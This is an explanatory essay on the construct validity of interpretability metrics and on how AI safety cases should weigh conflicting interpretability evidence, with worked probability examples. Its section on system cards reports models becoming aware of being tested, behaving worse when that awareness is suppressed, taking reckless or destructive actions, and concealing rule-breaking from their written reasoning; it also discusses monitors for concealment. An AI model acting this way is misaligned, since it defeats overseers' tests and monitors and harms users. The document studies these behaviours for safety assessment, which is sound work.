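| A latent with an accurate description is active on text that fits it | Weak (a correlation of 0.24 between the two scores) |
| A latent with an accurate description also has effects that are easy to describe | Slightly negative |

Most of these relations are weak or depend on the conditions. Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that when two tests don't correlate as expected, we can't tell from that alone whether the fault lies in one test, the other, or the idea of the construct. Similarly, Campbell and Fiske wrote that when two methods disagree, both may be poor, one may measure something else, or the trait may be "not a functional unity".

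Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, applies this approach to AI. He recommends four steps:

1. Write down the network before designing any benchmark. For reasoning, it might include a positive relation to working memory and no relation to emotional intelligence.
2. Design benchmarks for narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, and validate each one.
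3. Combine the task scores into scores for broader capabilities, and check whether they correlate across models as the network predicts.
4. If they don't, revise the benchmarks or the network.

Freiesleben prefers this account to two rivals. On the causal account, a test is valid only if the property exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. He considers it hard to show that a language model contains something, such as reasoning, that could affect scores in this way. On the inferential account, validity depends on whether the evidence justifies how people interpret and use a score. He objects that this does little to explain what a complex construct is.

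The causal account has another problem, because interpretability depends partly on the person. For the students Fürnkranz and colleagues described, whether a larger model was more understandable depended on how familiar they were with the subject. No component of the model could explain that by itself.

When data and network conflict, Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. That is sensible advice for a metric like SCR, which undervalued a perfect SAE, but it helps less when both metrics work as intended. Changing the network also changes what the word means, so two researchers with different networks for "reasoning" are using different concepts.

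An unclear concept can still become precise. Cronbach and Meehl's example is temperature, which began with the observation that some things feel hotter than others. Thermometer readings matched touch fairly well but were more consistent and revealed simpler laws, so people came to trust them over their own skin. Interpretability might develop in the same way, with human judgement as the starting point and a better measure replacing it. But no interpretability score has yet made many observations more regular, as thermometers did.

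### Three sources of disagreement about faithfulness

A shared network also requires people to agree on what their terms mean. Cronbach and Meehl imagine two users of a test for aggressiveness. One uses "aggressiveness" to mean overt assault, and the other includes repressed hostility. The same evidence could convince one of them that the test is valid and the other that it isn't.

For faithfulness, Shanklin and colleagues separate this kind of dispute from two others:

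- **Rival concepts.** People disagree about what would make an explanation accurate at all. One might require the model's internal computation to run through the explanation, while another might only require the model's score to fall without the features it names.
- **Different specifications.** People agree on the concept but complete it differently for different purposes, for example by choosing which changes to the input matter.
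- **Different indicators.** People agree on exactly what to measure, but their procedures estimate it with different errors.

Shanklin and colleagues think differences in specification best explain the conflicts among the eight metrics they studied. All eight judge an explanation by comparing the model's scores on the original input and on altered inputs, so they seem to share a standard of accuracy. They differ in what they take the explanation to claim, which altered inputs they use to test that claim, and how they combine the results. The functional reproduces each metric's ranking exactly, so the metrics differ in what they define rather than in how well they estimate it.

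They also argue that the requirement itself does not determine these choices. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim. A list of important features does not specify one, so the claim has to be chosen based on the explanation's purpose.

If this reading is right, metrics should agree once people choose the same specification, and some results fit. The three circuit-finding methods that had seemed to fail on a tiny transformer succeeded once Miller and colleagues matched the type of ablation. Disentanglement scores that measure compactness also agreed closely when Locatello and colleagues computed them from the same table. But a shared definition is not always enough. Two of Zhang and Sugiyama's metrics came from one logical definition and still ranked imperfect representations differently, because the definition gives no way to compare degrees of failure.

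### Reasons for denying credit

Shanklin and colleagues use credit denials to test whether a real purpose can settle these choices. A US lender that denies credit must tell the applicant the "principal reasons", which must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered. In 2022, Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to select these reasons when a machine-learning model makes the decision. Their method compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference in their scores among factors such as credit history, and reports the factors with the largest shares. The shares are Shapley values, which are computed by switching the factors from the reference's values to the applicant's one at a time, recording each change in the score, and averaging each factor's changes over all possible orders.

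The purpose of the notice is a good reason to choose a reference close to the approval threshold. A notice explains why the lender denied an application instead of approving it, so the comparison should involve the standard for approval. The notice is also meant to help applicants see where they fell short. One of the regulator's examples compares applicants with people at or slightly above the passing score. Nair and colleagues' method allows such a reference, although their own illustration used a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

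The purpose doesn't settle how to treat factors that act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, the score is the log-odds of default, so higher is worse. A short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to the score, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Credit history adds 4 in the half of the possible orders where it switches after credit use and 0 in the other half, so its share is the average, 2. Credit use also gets a share of 2.

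| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in score if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. If the lender's figure for credit use were wrong, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it, even though correcting it would lower the score more than correcting either listed factor.

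Ranking factors by their individual effects instead would put credit history and credit use first, but correcting both lowers the score by only 4, because correcting one already removes the whole joint effect. Correcting late payments and either of the other two lowers the score by 7, the most for any pair. Shanklin and colleagues add that if a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad, correcting one alone changes nothing, so a ranking by individual effects would give neither factor any importance. They conclude that the aim of helping applicants is a reason against using the Shapley ranking here, but does not determine which rule should replace it.

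### Objections to the specification argument

The argument covers only feature attributions and selected features that explain one output, not circuits or SAE latents. The functional also excludes metrics that change the model, such as remove and retrain. It ranks explanations of one model's prediction rather than ranking models. Even a complete specification of faithfulness would not settle whether people can understand the explanation.

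The choice of metrics may also explain why Shanklin and colleagues found no rival concepts. A metric fits the functional only if it judges explanations by the model's scores on inputs, so a metric based on the model's internal computation could not have been among the eight. Drori's criticism of circuits is about this difference between outputs and internal computation. His circuit for the nonsense task could pass a test of outputs without showing what the model computes. People who disagree about whether this circuit is faithful have different concepts of faithfulness.

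The exact reconstructions do not rule out measurement error either. A functional could also reproduce two bad estimates of the same quantity, since each has an exact formula. For example, replacing missing pixels with the average colour and replacing them with random colours might specify two different claims, or they might be two crude ways of removing the same information. Shanklin and colleagues accept that some choices, including what to put in place of a missing feature, could either specify different claims or introduce measurement error.

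A flexible requirement could also let a developer choose whichever specification gives the best result. Publishing the specification with its justification, as Shanklin and colleagues recommend, would make this easier to detect. Choosing the specification before seeing any scores would be a stronger safeguard. For faithfulness scores on attributions, the specification argument still explains more of the disagreement than noise does, but it should not be extended to interpretability as a whole.

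### Do more interpretable autoencoders steer models better?

We can also judge a score by whether it predicts something useful outside the test. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability should help people fix known failures, detect faulty reasoning behind correct answers, and predict failures in advance. This requires its claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. In their toy example, a translation model is trained on texts in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron active for all of them could mean "doctor" or "male", and only text with female doctors or men who aren't doctors can show which. If the neuron means "doctor", its role in choosing masculine words is a sign of bias.

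Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether SAEs with higher automated scores are better for steering, which means strengthening a latent to push the model's output towards a concept. They trained 90 SAEs, one for every combination of three language models, five architectures and six levels of sparsity. They computed the automated score from 1,000 latents per SAE. For the steering score, they strengthened each of 100 latents while the model responded to ten instructions. Five instructions served to choose the strength, and the other five to evaluate it. A language model then rated the text from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept (C), followed the instruction (I) and read fluently (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean,

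3/(1/C + 1/I + 1/F).

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three gives zero overall.

Across the 90 SAEs, Kendall's tau between interpretability and steering was 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the two scores put about 65% of pairs of SAEs in the same order and 35% in opposite orders. The relation was strongest (tau of 0.54) in the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 latents active at a time, and had disappeared in those with about 520. It was positive for four of the architectures and negative for the fifth, Gated, but there were only 18 Gated SAEs, so the negative value could be due to chance.

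The true correlation could be lower or higher than 0.30. Language models judged both properties, so a shared bias may have raised the correlation. Noise would have lowered it, and the steering scores were probably noisy because they averaged only 0.13 to 0.17 out of 2. Either way, an automated interpretability score is a poor guide to which SAE will steer best.

Wang and colleagues also tried to select the latents that steer well, by measuring how much strengthening a latent changes the model's confidence in its most likely next words. They report that interpretability no longer predicted steering after this selection (tau of −0.07). But that figure compares interpretability with each SAE's *percentage* improvement, which favours SAEs with low initial steering scores. An SAE that improves from 0.05 to 0.10 gains 100%, while one that improves from 0.20 to 0.30 gains only 50% but still steers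 much better. The result therefore doesn't show that interpretability is irrelevant to how well the best latents steer.

### Simple baselines and the replies

SAEs have also done badly against simpler tools. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) introduced the steering test in *AxBench* and found that asking the model in plain words to include a concept worked better than any method that altered its activations. SAEs were not competitive at steering or at detecting concepts. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared classifiers trained on SAE latents with classifiers trained on ordinary activations. They chose conditions where readable latents might help, such as few examples or wrong labels. The latents did better on some data sets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results.

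One reply is that these tests used the wrong latents. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued that SAEs steer well if researchers choose latents by their effect on the model's output instead of by the text that activates them. Wang and colleagues compared this selection method with their own.

| Average steering score (maximum 2) | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
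| Selection by effect on output | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selection by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selection clearly helps, which supports the view that recognising a latent and using it to control a model are separate matters. But the scores remain low, and Wang and colleagues kept the best-performing subset for each SAE, which may have inflated their results somewhat.

Another reply is that the baselines require someone to know the concept in advance, in order to ask for it or label examples of it, whereas an SAE might reveal a concept that nobody was looking for. Neither comparison tested this. To test it fairly, researchers could hide an unexpected behaviour in several models and compare how often people find it with and without the SAE.

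Steering is also only one use of a latent. A latent can show what a model represents without being a good way to change it, just as a thermometer shows a room's temperature but moving its needle doesn't warm the room. Poor steering therefore doesn't prove that a latent is hard to understand, but it does weaken the case for treating a high automated score as evidence that people can control the model. If all these uses depended on a single broad property, the score should have predicted steering much better than it did.

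Researchers could test this more directly by measuring recognition, prediction, error correction and control in each of a varied set of models, using at least two methods for every property. They would need about 85 models for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between two scores. The 90 SAEs of Wang and colleagues reach that number, but they come from only three language models.

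## How should a safety case handle interpretability evidence that conflicts?

Few interpretability scores have passed a test of that kind, but developers have to decide now whether to release their models. They can justify such a decision with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The car industry and healthcare already use safety cases. For AI systems, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists "mechanistic" evidence as one of seven families of evidence. A conflict between two interpretability scores could refute a claim in the safety case, weaken part of its support or make no difference, depending on the claim.

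### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the world, such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Evidence is data that supports a claim, and an argument is an inference from evidence to a claim or from one claim to another. Large claims rest on smaller ones. In the paper's example, the developer claims that it could detect a new type of cyberattack and take the AI offline within seven days. This rests on three claims about monitoring, revising the safety case and shutting the system down. It also needs a side-claim that these steps follow each other without delay, because gaps between them could push the total past seven days.

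Evidence usually enters the argument in two steps, which *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) illustrates with software testing. The evidence first supports a claim about a measurement, such as how much of the code the tests covered. That claim then supports a more useful one, such as that the software has no unreachable code. With interpretability, the measured claim might be that a latent has a detection score of 0.95, and the useful claim might be that the latent will reveal when a model hides that it broke a rule. The measured claims from two metrics can both be true and still support opposite useful claims.

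### Three kinds of defeater

A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt part of the argument. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, even if the evidence is sound.

Suppose a developer wants to monitor a coding agent with a latent described as "hiding a broken rule". The claim is that the latent is active in at least 95% of the cases where the agent does this, and the evidence is the detection score of 0.95. Each of these discoveries would be a different kind of defeater:

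| Discovery | Kind of defeater |
|---|---|
| The latent is active in only half of 200 staged cases of concealment | Rebutting |
| The detection score falls to 0.70 on a new sample of passages | Undermining |
| The inactive passages in the detection test were random text, so the test could hardly reveal missed cases | Undercutting |

The same categories apply to the conflicts between metrics in earlier experiments. If the gap between two scores is smaller than the minimum reliable difference, noise undermines the evidence. If a metric scores a random network as highly as a trained one, that undercuts any inference from the score to what training produced. If two sound metrics test the same claim and keep disagreeing, the unfavourable result is a rebutting defeater.

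Probes are another common source of undercutting defeaters. A probe is a classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may never use it. Barez and colleagues therefore consider it inappropriate to evaluate alignment or safety from probing results.

A result can be a defeater for one claim and irrelevant to another. Chanin scored two Gemma SAEs repeatedly, and the larger one did better on automated interpretability and worse on sparse probing. The probing result counts against the claim that the larger SAE is more interpretable overall, but not against the narrower claim that its latents are easier to describe.

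These kinds of defeater can be hard to separate in practice. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) sorted defeaters from six safety arguments into seven broad categories, which they acknowledge can overlap. They class "inadequate metrics" as a doubt about evidence. Their example is a drone whose safe maximum wind speed comes from metrics that ignore the age of its airframe. Someone could call this poor evidence, or good evidence about new drones that doesn't support a claim about old ones.

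A defeater can itself be defeated. If the 200 staged cases were so unrealistic that the agent was not hiding anything, the latent's inactivity would be weak evidence about real concealment. Bloomfield and Rushby require developers to defeat every defeater, or show that the remaining doubt poses negligible risk, before they put a number on their confidence. Under this rule, a developer can't deal with an unfavourable score just by averaging it with a favourable one.

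### Conflicting evidence in Anthropic's system cards

In a system card, a developer describes a new model and its safety tests. Anthropic's cards include interpretability evidence, some of which conflicts with more reassuring results.

An early example is the 2025 assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic's researchers found that the model became increasingly aware of being tested during the later stages of training, and that SAE latents related to evaluations became active more often. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a commentary on interpretability research, reports that the model's misalignment rate rose from 0% in the original test to 8% when researchers subtracted a pattern for evaluation awareness from its activations.

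The signs of awareness undercut the inference from good behaviour in tests to good behaviour in use. The 8% may also be rebutting evidence against the claim that the model would behave well if it did not suspect a test. But changing a model's activations can affect its behaviour in other ways, so 8% isn't a direct estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

The 2026 cards contain similar conflicts. In its card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware these actions are transgressive. *Section 4a*, from an outside summary of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, describes internal signs of rule-breaking and concealment in cases where the model's written reasoning showed neither.

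For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used interpretability tools to score audit transcripts from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects the awareness to a concrete choice the model makes. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that 43% of transcripts reached this level, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the card leaves the true prevalence unclear and gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes behaviour. Without that estimate, a reader knows that evaluation awareness weakens the evidence from the behavioural tests, but not by how much.

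In all these examples, interpretability evidence conflicts with a model's behaviour or written reasoning. None of them shows how Anthropic would report a conflict between two interpretability methods, such as when a latent for concealment stays inactive but another method detects concealment.

One of those methods is an activation verbaliser, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same outside summary, the verbaliser for Mythos Preview may make things up, so Anthropic treats a concept as solid evidence only if it comes up consistently at different positions in the text. This guards against random errors, but it helps less with a problem that Barez and colleagues describe, in which a verbaliser works out the original text from the activations and then infers a plausible description from the text. The same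 wrong inference could then appear at every position. Repeated results are therefore weaker evidence if they could all be wrong for the same reason.

### How much a second score adds

Suppose a metric passes a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a fail multiplies them by 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. If a second metric has the same error rates and the two make their errors independently, we can multiply the effects. Starting from even odds:

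| Results | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 16 | 94% |
| One passes, one fails | 1 | 50% |
| Both fail | 1/16 | 6% |

One pass and one fail cancel exactly, so the claim is as likely to be true as it was before the metrics were run. Such a split happens 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, so a single split isn't a sign that either metric is broken.

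Conflicting results do not always cancel out, however. Suppose the second metric passes false claims as often as true ones, 80% of the time. Its pass multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.8 = 1 and its fail by 0.2/0.2 = 1, so neither result changes the odds. If the first metric passes and this one fails, the odds are still multiplied by 4, and the probability is 80%. Treating the results as an even split would discard the good evidence from the first metric.

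Now suppose the second metric passes true claims 95% of the time and false ones 50% of the time. A pass is weak evidence, multiplying the odds by only 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, but a fail multiplies them by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. A pass on the first metric and a fail on the second together multiply the odds by 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, which lowers the probability from 50% to 29%.

Work on safety cases uses several measures of this kind. Bloomfield and Rushby give one from the statistician I. J. Good,

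log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)],

where E is the evidence and C is the claim. With logarithms to base 2, a pass on the 80/20 metric has a weight of 2, a fail has a weight of −2, and any result from the useless metric has a weight of 0. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out the framework that Barrett and colleagues apply, uses a different measure with the same interpretation: a value near zero means weak evidence, and a negative value means counterevidence.

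The weight matters because the final probability can be high even when the evidence is worthless. If people were already 95% sure of a claim, they would still be 95% sure after a pass from the useless metric. A safety case that reported only the 95% would make the metric look much more informative than it was.

The error rates are hard to find because researchers would need many models in which they knew whether the claim was true, such as models in which they had planted the behaviour themselves. Many safety engineers also distrust numerical estimates of confidence. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one viewed them positively.

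The numbers can still show how demanding a safety case is. Barrett and colleagues found that a safety case fragment with seven components needed 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. From even odds, three independent passes on 80/20 metrics give odds of 64 to 1, or 98.5%. That is below 99.3%, so even one component would need four passes. Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the formula behind this calculation, no longer recommend it for general use because its results are so conservative. They still consider it appropriate for some arguments, including those where every step must succeed.

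### Shared data and shared judges

Two metrics that use the same passages or the same language model as a judge rarely make independent errors. We can multiply their effects only if, once we know whether the claim is true, one metric's result tells us nothing more about the other's. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, call this conditional probabilistic independence. They distinguish it from a difference in materials, theories or equipment, which does not guarantee it.

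If the second 80/20 metric always copies the first metric's result, two passes multiply the odds by 4, instead of 16 for independent metrics. If it copies the first metric's result half the time and is independent otherwise, the probability that both metrics pass is 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.72 for a true claim and 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.12 for a false one, so two passes multiply the odds by 0.72/0.12 = 6.

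Barrett and colleagues give a general formula for what a second piece of evidence adds:

P(C | E₂ and E₁) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁).

A second result adds the most support for a claim when it would be unlikely given the first result alone but likely if the claim were also true. Suppose the claim starts at even odds, and two independent metrics each pass with probability 0.80 if it is true and 0.20 if it is false. One pass raises the claim's probability to 0.80. The chance of a second pass is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 overall and 0.80 if the claim is true. A second pass therefore multiplies the claim's probability by 0.80/0.68 = 1.18, raising it to 0.94. If the second metric is a perfect copy of the first, it is certain to pass once the first has passed, whether or not the claim is true, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.80.

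Agreement among apparently different methods has misled scientists before. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists using several ways of preserving samples, and both electron and light microscopes, reported a new structure in bacteria, the mesosome. Most scientists later concluded that mesosomes were artefacts. Stegenga and Menon point out that methods can safely share an assumption that is almost certainly true, such as the theory of optics behind a microscope. A shared assumption is a problem when it could easily be wrong, as is probably the case for the assumption that a language model can judge descriptions of subtle features.

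*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) analysed a safety case with two separate arguments, or legs, for the claim that a software system fails less than once in every 1,000 times it is needed. One leg was based on testing and the other on a proof that the software matched its specification. In a fairly plausible example, adding the second leg reduced the remaining doubt to a third.

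However, the legs were not fully independent. Someone has to decide which test results count as correct, and a person who got the specification wrong may well get this wrong too. Two interpretability metrics could be dependent in a similar way if the same judge model scores both.

Littlewood and Wright also found that a second leg can *lower* confidence even when it fully supports the claim. A shared judge can have this effect. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the judge is faulty and passes everything. If the judge is sound, each metric independently passes a true claim half the time and a false one 5% of the time. From even odds, the results are:

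| | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One metric run, and it passes | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.60 | 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.24 | 71% |
| Two metrics run, and both pass | 0.8 × 0.5² + 0.2 = 0.40 | 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 = 0.20 | 66% |

A sound judge would rarely pass even a true claim twice, so two passes raise the probability that the judge is faulty. Littlewood and Wright do not say how often such cases arise with real systems and experts.

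If nobody knows how far two legs overlap, the safety case can give a range for their combined confidence. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, each leg alone gives 49% confidence. Their combined confidence ranges from 49% if they address exactly the same doubts to 98% if they address entirely different ones. If they are independent, it is 74%.

They also treat independence as a side-claim that needs its own support. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence and a second method gives 90%. If the two are independent, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10% = 0.5%, so together they give 99.5%. If we are only 90% sure that they are independent, their formula multiplies 99.5% by 90% and gives 89.5%. That is less than testing gives by itself, which seems too pessimistic, because testing would still support the claim even if the methods overlapped. But the example shows how little a second method can add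 when its independence is in doubt.

### Comparing the policies

A developer with conflicting scores could trust the worst one, average them, choose the metric that fits the claim, or accept the claim only if all the metrics agree. To compare these policies, suppose there are three independent metrics. In the first scenario, all three are 80/20 metrics. In the second, only the metric that fits the claim is an 80/20 metric, and the other two each pass half of all claims at random. The table gives the share of true and false claims that each policy accepts. It also includes waiting for the results and reporting the best one.

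| Policy | All three valid: true, false | One valid: true, false |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the worst score | 51%, 1% | 20%, 5% |
| Average (at least two must pass) | 90%, 10% | 65%, 35% |
| Choose the metric by the claim | 80%, 20% | 80%, 20% |
| Report the best score afterwards | 99%, 49% | 95%, 80% |

Trusting the worst score is the most cautious policy, and it has a precedent. Littlewood and Wright note that the UK nuclear industry would not accept a system that failed in testing, whatever the statistics implied about its reliability. But a failed safety test shows that the system can fail, whereas a low interpretability score may only mean that the metric is bad. SCR, for example, undervalued a perfect SAE. Each extra metric also makes a true claim harder to establish. If five valid metrics each independently pass 80% of true claims, only 0.8⁵ = 33% of true claims would pass all five. This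 gives developers a reason to run fewer metrics.

Averaging the metrics works well when all of them are valid and badly when most are not. It can also hide the result that matters. If the latent for concealment has a detection score of 0.95 but a sensitivity of 0.50, the average is 0.725, which obscures how often the latent misses concealment, and those missed cases are the ones that could cause harm.

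Averaging is appropriate in some arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby use a weighted average when each claim covers a separate part of the risk. In their example, one hazard accounts for 60% of the risk, a second for 30%, and everything else for 10%. Confidence of 90%, 95% and 80% in these parts gives 90.5% overall. A developer could do the same with a monitor's results on different kinds of task. When one leg of an argument covers only doubts that another leg already covers, they use the higher of the two confidence levels. Both rules apply to claims that have already survived their defeaters, so neither justifies averaging a pass with an unexplained fail.

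Choosing the metric based on the claim is the only policy in the table that does equally well in both scenarios, because irrelevant metrics can't affect it. But it gives up the extra accuracy of the other two policies when they are valid. It also works only if the claim is specific enough to determine the metric, and in the credit-denial example, even a clear purpose left several metrics to choose from. A developer who chose the wrong metric would have no way to discover the mistake unless other metrics were still available as possible defeaters.

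Requiring all metrics to agree means accepting the same claims as trusting the worst score, but when the metrics split, the claim is left undecided instead of rejected. With three valid metrics, 48% of claims would be undecided. Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, makes the more basic objection that methods often disagree, and that requiring agreement gives us no way to decide what to believe when they do.

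Stegenga separates two kinds of disagreement. Evidence is inconsistent if one technique supports a hypothesis and another supports its negation. It is incongruous if the techniques give results in such different terms that comparing them requires further assumptions. In his example, clinical experience suggested that influenza spreads by close contact, while mathematical models and some experiments suggested that it spreads through the air. Using more techniques had produced the disagreement, and scientists had no agreed method for weighing the results.

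*Robust and Discordant Evidence* (2015), a reply to Stegenga, argues that agreement is still important as an aim of inquiry. The two positions are partly compatible, because a demand for agreement can push researchers to find out why two metrics differ, even if it can't settle which one to believe in the meantime.

The conflict between modularity and node count in Zhang's pruned image models is a case of incongruity, so the two metrics need not agree. A safety case that depends on small circuits should use node count, and modularity would then neither support the case nor count as a defeater.

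The best of these policies therefore seems to be choosing the metric based on the claim and keeping the other metrics as possible defeaters. This works only if the developer chooses the metric before seeing the results.

### Choosing a metric after the results

Suppose five independent metrics are pure noise, each equally likely to favour model A or model B. The probability that at least one favours A is 1 − (1/2)⁵ = 31/32, so a developer who wants to show that A is more interpretable will nearly always have a metric to cite, as will a developer who wants to show the same of B.

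Selective reporting also weakens the evidence from valid metrics. Suppose a developer runs five independent metrics, each of which passes 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. At least one metric will pass a false claim with probability 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%, and at least one will almost always pass a true claim. If the developer reports only one pass and omits the other results, that pass should multiply a reader's odds that the claim is true by about 1.5 instead of 4. If the reader learns that the claim failed on the other four metrics, the odds are multiplied by 4 × (1/4)⁴ = 1/64, which is strong evidence against the claim.

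Real metrics are often correlated, which leaves less room for selection than five independent ones would. But each metric has settings, such as the sample of text, the judge model or the number of latents to delete, and trying several of these gives more chances of a favourable result. A developer can select favourable results without being dishonest, since a metric that gives the expected answer can easily seem like the more sensible one. Gohar and colleagues include both "omission of key evidence" and "ignoring the counter-evidence" among the fallacies that weaken safety arguments.

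### A procedure for conflicting scores

Published methods for safety cases cover some of the steps below. The others are inferences from the calculations above and from the experiments on interpretability metrics.

1. State the claim (sourced). Following Bloomfield and Rushby, the developer separates what the metric measures from what the safety case needs. "The model is interpretable" is too vague for this. "The latent is active in at least 95% of cases where the agent hides a broken rule" is specific enough for a result to contradict it.

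2. Fix the metric in advance (inferred). The developer records the metric, its settings, the passing score and the reason the metric fits the claim, then publishes every result. Metrics outside the plan can still reveal defeaters, but a pass from one of them should count for less.

3. Run repeats and null models (partly sourced). Barez and colleagues recommend a control task for probes, in which researchers assign labels at random and train the same kind of probe to predict them. A probe that is 92% accurate on the real labels and 88% accurate on random ones has a selectivity of only 4 percentage points. Extending these checks to every interpretability score in a safety case is an inference. The null model has to match the claim, and the repeats have to cover whatever the claim generalises over.

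4. Classify the conflict (partly sourced). The three kinds of defeater come from the safety-case literature, while the rules for sorting metric conflicts into them are inferred. The developer can check for noise first, then for an invalid metric, and then for a difference in what the metrics test. A conflict that survives all three checks is probably a rebutting defeater. The favourable score needs the same checks as the unfavourable one.

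5. Record the defeater (sourced). Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, derived 16 criteria for such records from 46 papers. They include how someone found the defeater, which version of the system it affects, who raised it and why, how severe it is, what risk remains, and what should trigger another review. The card also preserves the challenges and replies, including rejected ones. For the concealment latent, it would record the 200 staged cases, the misses, any objection that the staging was unrealistic, and a requirement to repeat the test whenever the model is retrained. So far, the method has only two case studies behind it.

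A record is more useful if outsiders can examine it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a safety case explain any lack of consensus with outside sources. It also reports that customers could use a frontier model's safety case in safety cases for their own products, but that frontier developers do not currently give them one.

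6. Narrow the claim or rely on other evidence (partly sourced). Barrett, Fox and colleagues point out that a developer may be able to support a weaker claim with more confidence. If the latent was active in 100 of the 200 staged cases, the developer could claim only that it detects roughly half of similar cases. Whether that is enough depends on the rest of the safety case. The developer could switch to a control argument, which accepts that the agent could cause harm and shows that other measures would prevent it. Inferring from the missed cases, those measures should work even when the latent is inactive, for example by having people review every change to the code and giving the agent no access to systems where a hidden mistake could do serious damage.
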